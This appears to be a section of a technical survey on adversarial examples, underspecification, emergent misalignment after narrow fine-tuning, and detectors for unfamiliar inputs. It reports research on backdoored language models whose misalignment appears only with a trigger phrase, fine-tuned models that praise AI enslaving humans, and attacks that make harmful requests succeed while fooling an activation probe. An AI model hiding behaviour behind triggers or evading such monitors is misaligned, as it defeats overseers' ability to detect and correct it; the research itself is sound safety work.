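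Later work has confirmed the experiment but narrowed the conclusion. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated it on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0 and 33.4 percent. They then used a method Nakkiran proposed in 2019 to create adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained the same way from different random seeds. Networks trained on those examples reached only 11.3 and 7.8 percent. Such examples exploit quirks of a single network, and most stop working after a random crop, flip or similar change. About 40 percent of the successful attacks on an ordinary network barely affected the outputs of the other networks when the allowed change was 3/255, but only 0.2 percent did at 8/255, so stronger attacks relied almost entirely on shared features.

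Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust" data set, containing only the features that an adversarially trained network responds to, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' version of the experiment, a network trained this way classified 42.2 percent of images correctly under attack at 3/255, but only 2.0 percent at 8/255, compared with 61.6 percent for adversarial training. They conclude that the network still learned fragile features from the supposedly robust images. Removing fragile features from the data therefore does not reliably keep them out of a network.

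Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful fragile features are. They trained networks in four ways, three of which need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, relative to a network trained on normal images. On CIFAR-10, training on images containing only robust features kept at least 79 percent of the normal accuracy under all four methods. Training on images containing only fragile features kept as little as 31 percent. Li and colleagues therefore regard fragile features as shortcuts specific to learning from labels.

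Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that much of networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples comes from storing features as overlapping directions. If one feature's direction has a dot product of 0.05 with those of 200 others, raising each of the others by 0.02 raises the first feature's reading by 0.2. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can change many features together so that the interference adds up.

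Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, makes networks easier to attack. In small networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition, though reconstruction error is only an indirect measure of it.

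The accounts of Ilyas and colleagues and of Gorton and Lewis may describe the same process. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On synthetic data with known features, the network dropped exactly the fragile ones.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

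The lesion classifier learned to use the ink marks because they helped in its training data. Two networks trained in the same way should both learn to use them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another kind of failure, in which the training data neither favour a shortcut nor rule it out. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks with equally good test scores.

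Suppose a classifier uses two numbers, one for an animal's shape and one for its background, and each is 1 for every camel and −1 for every cow in the training data. It could weight shape and background by 1 and 0, by 0 and 1, or by 0.5 and 0.5. All three give the same output on every training image and on every test image from the same source, however large the test set is. For a camel on grass, where shape is 1 and background is −1, the outputs are 1, −1 and 0.

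D'Amour and colleagues studied realistic systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records. They trained the same network several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and confirmed that the test scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests, which compare results across groups of inputs, use data from a changed source, or alter one aspect of an input at a time. They looked for differences between the networks' results, since a uniform drop could simply mean that the new data were harder, and found them in every application.

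Developers can compare the outputs of several separately trained copies of a network on an unfamiliar input. If the copies disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

### When accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy elsewhere

Average accuracy on unfamiliar data is more predictable than these examples suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of many models on familiar data and on data from a changed source. The two accuracies were strongly correlated on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. The correlation held across architectures, training settings, and amounts of training data and training time.

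When networks' accuracy on new inputs follows a straight line against their accuracy on familiar ones, the line can be used to make forecasts. If networks with 80 and 90 percent accuracy on familiar images score 60 and 75 percent on new ones, the line predicts about 67.5 percent for a network that scores 85. Fitting the line requires labelled data from the new source, at least for the first few networks, because the line differs from one change of source to another. In 2022 Baek and colleagues found that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree with each other tends to follow nearly the same one. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so this finding reduces the need for labelled data.

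The correlation between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on shifted data was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. In a simple model by Miller and colleagues, the correlation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance, which measures how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. Shortcuts can even reverse the correlation, as when a lesion classifier that relies more on ink marks scores higher on the test set but does worse on patients without those marks.

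A close linear fit between networks' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data does not rule out underspecification. If accuracy on familiar data ranges from 40 to 95 percent, a line can fit the networks closely even though two with the same test score differ by several points on the new data. In a medical application, most of that difference may come from one group of patients.

### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misalignment

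When developers fine-tune a language model, they train it further on a smaller set of examples, and ordinary questions can then be unlike its latest training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers whose code contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes praised AI enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice when asked about unrelated subjects. It did so in about 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and about 6 percent of answers to a broader set chosen in advance, while the original model almost never did. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

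Control experiments help to identify the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough. A model trained to comply with harmful requests also behaved differently from the one trained on insecure code. When the training data contained flawed code only in response to requests with a certain trigger phrase, the model became misaligned only when the phrase was present, so a test without the phrase would have detected almost none of the misalignment.

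Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sports. The effect is therefore not limited to code or to one company's model. Their most affected model gave misaligned answers about 40 percent of the time.

Several studies have traced misalignment caused by fine-tuning to internal features. Researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found a few features associated with misaligned characters. Strengthening the most important one, which they called a toxic persona, made the model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a single direction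 in one misaligned model's activations, and removing it also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data. These interventions are better evidence of a feature's role than an autoencoder's interpretability score, because they change what the model does.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning varies across evaluation questions. They tried different training schedules on one narrow data set but found no strong example of a model that fitted the data as well and stayed better aligned. Fine-tuning shifted activations similarly on the training prompts and the evaluation questions, largely in the same directions, so training on the prompts also changed how the model processed the questions.

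A gradient step on one input also changes the network's output on other inputs, by an amount that the neural tangent kernel gives for a small step, so some spread is to be expected. Predicting emergent misalignment this way would have required computing how training on the coding examples affects answers to questions on subjects such as the future of humanity, and tracking that effect through thousands of steps as the kernel itself changed.

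Nobody seems to have made such a prediction. Turner and colleagues cite a survey in which experts, asked before the first results were published, found them highly unexpected. Zhang and colleagues could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning, using only its activations on the evaluation questions before that fine-tuning. But fitting such a predictor requires scores from models that have already been fine-tuned, so it could not have revealed the effect before someone found it. It might still help developers decide which questions to test after the next round of fine-tuning.

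### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is hard to predict, another option is to recognise those inputs and refuse to answer or call a person. The simplest detector rejects inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. Hein and colleagues measured how well this works for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with the threshold set so that 95 percent of familiar images pass. They tested an ordinary classifier and one trained to have low confidence on noise images, including the worst variation an attack could find near each one:

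| Unfamiliar input | Passes, ordinary classifier | Passes, after training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Random noise | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 59.0% |

The extra training didn't reduce accuracy on familiar images, and it helped the classifier recognise some kinds of unfamiliar input other than noise. It made no real difference for photographs of other objects, which look much more like the training images.

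False alarms are a problem too. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector rejects 5 percent of familiar ones, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each unfamiliar input it could catch.

A detector could also reject inputs that produce unusually small activations in a network's later layers, since Kang and colleagues found that these activations tend to shrink on unfamiliar images. This would catch many rotated digits and blurred faces, but it would miss the adversarial examples and speckled faces in the same study, because their activations were larger than normal.

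A more common monitor is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, using weights learned from labelled examples, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on language models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Given one prompt that led to misbehaviour and one that did not, the probe gave the first a higher score more than 99 percent of the time, although its training examples did not include the trigger. Misbehaviour that developers plant may leave a clearer trace in the activations than misbehaviour that arises by accident.

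Probes have the same weaknesses as other learned classifiers. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues searched for prompts that would make a language model comply with harmful requests while a probe classified its activations as harmless. In some experiments, the share of attacks the probe caught fell from 100 percent to zero, while about 90 percent of the attacks still succeeded.

It is hard to measure how unfamiliar an input is without using a learned model, because there is no general formula for "unfamiliar" and distance in pixels is a poor substitute. Even Kang and colleagues' unfamiliarity score relies on a classifier trained to tell new images from training images using another network's features. They point out that the score can be high for a harmless subset of the training data. If the new set consisted entirely of poodles from the original images, the classifier could learn to pick out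 poodles, even though the network being tested classifies them well.

Without a mathematical definition of "unfamiliar", a verifier could prove that a probe raises an alarm on every input in a small box, but not on every unfamiliar input.
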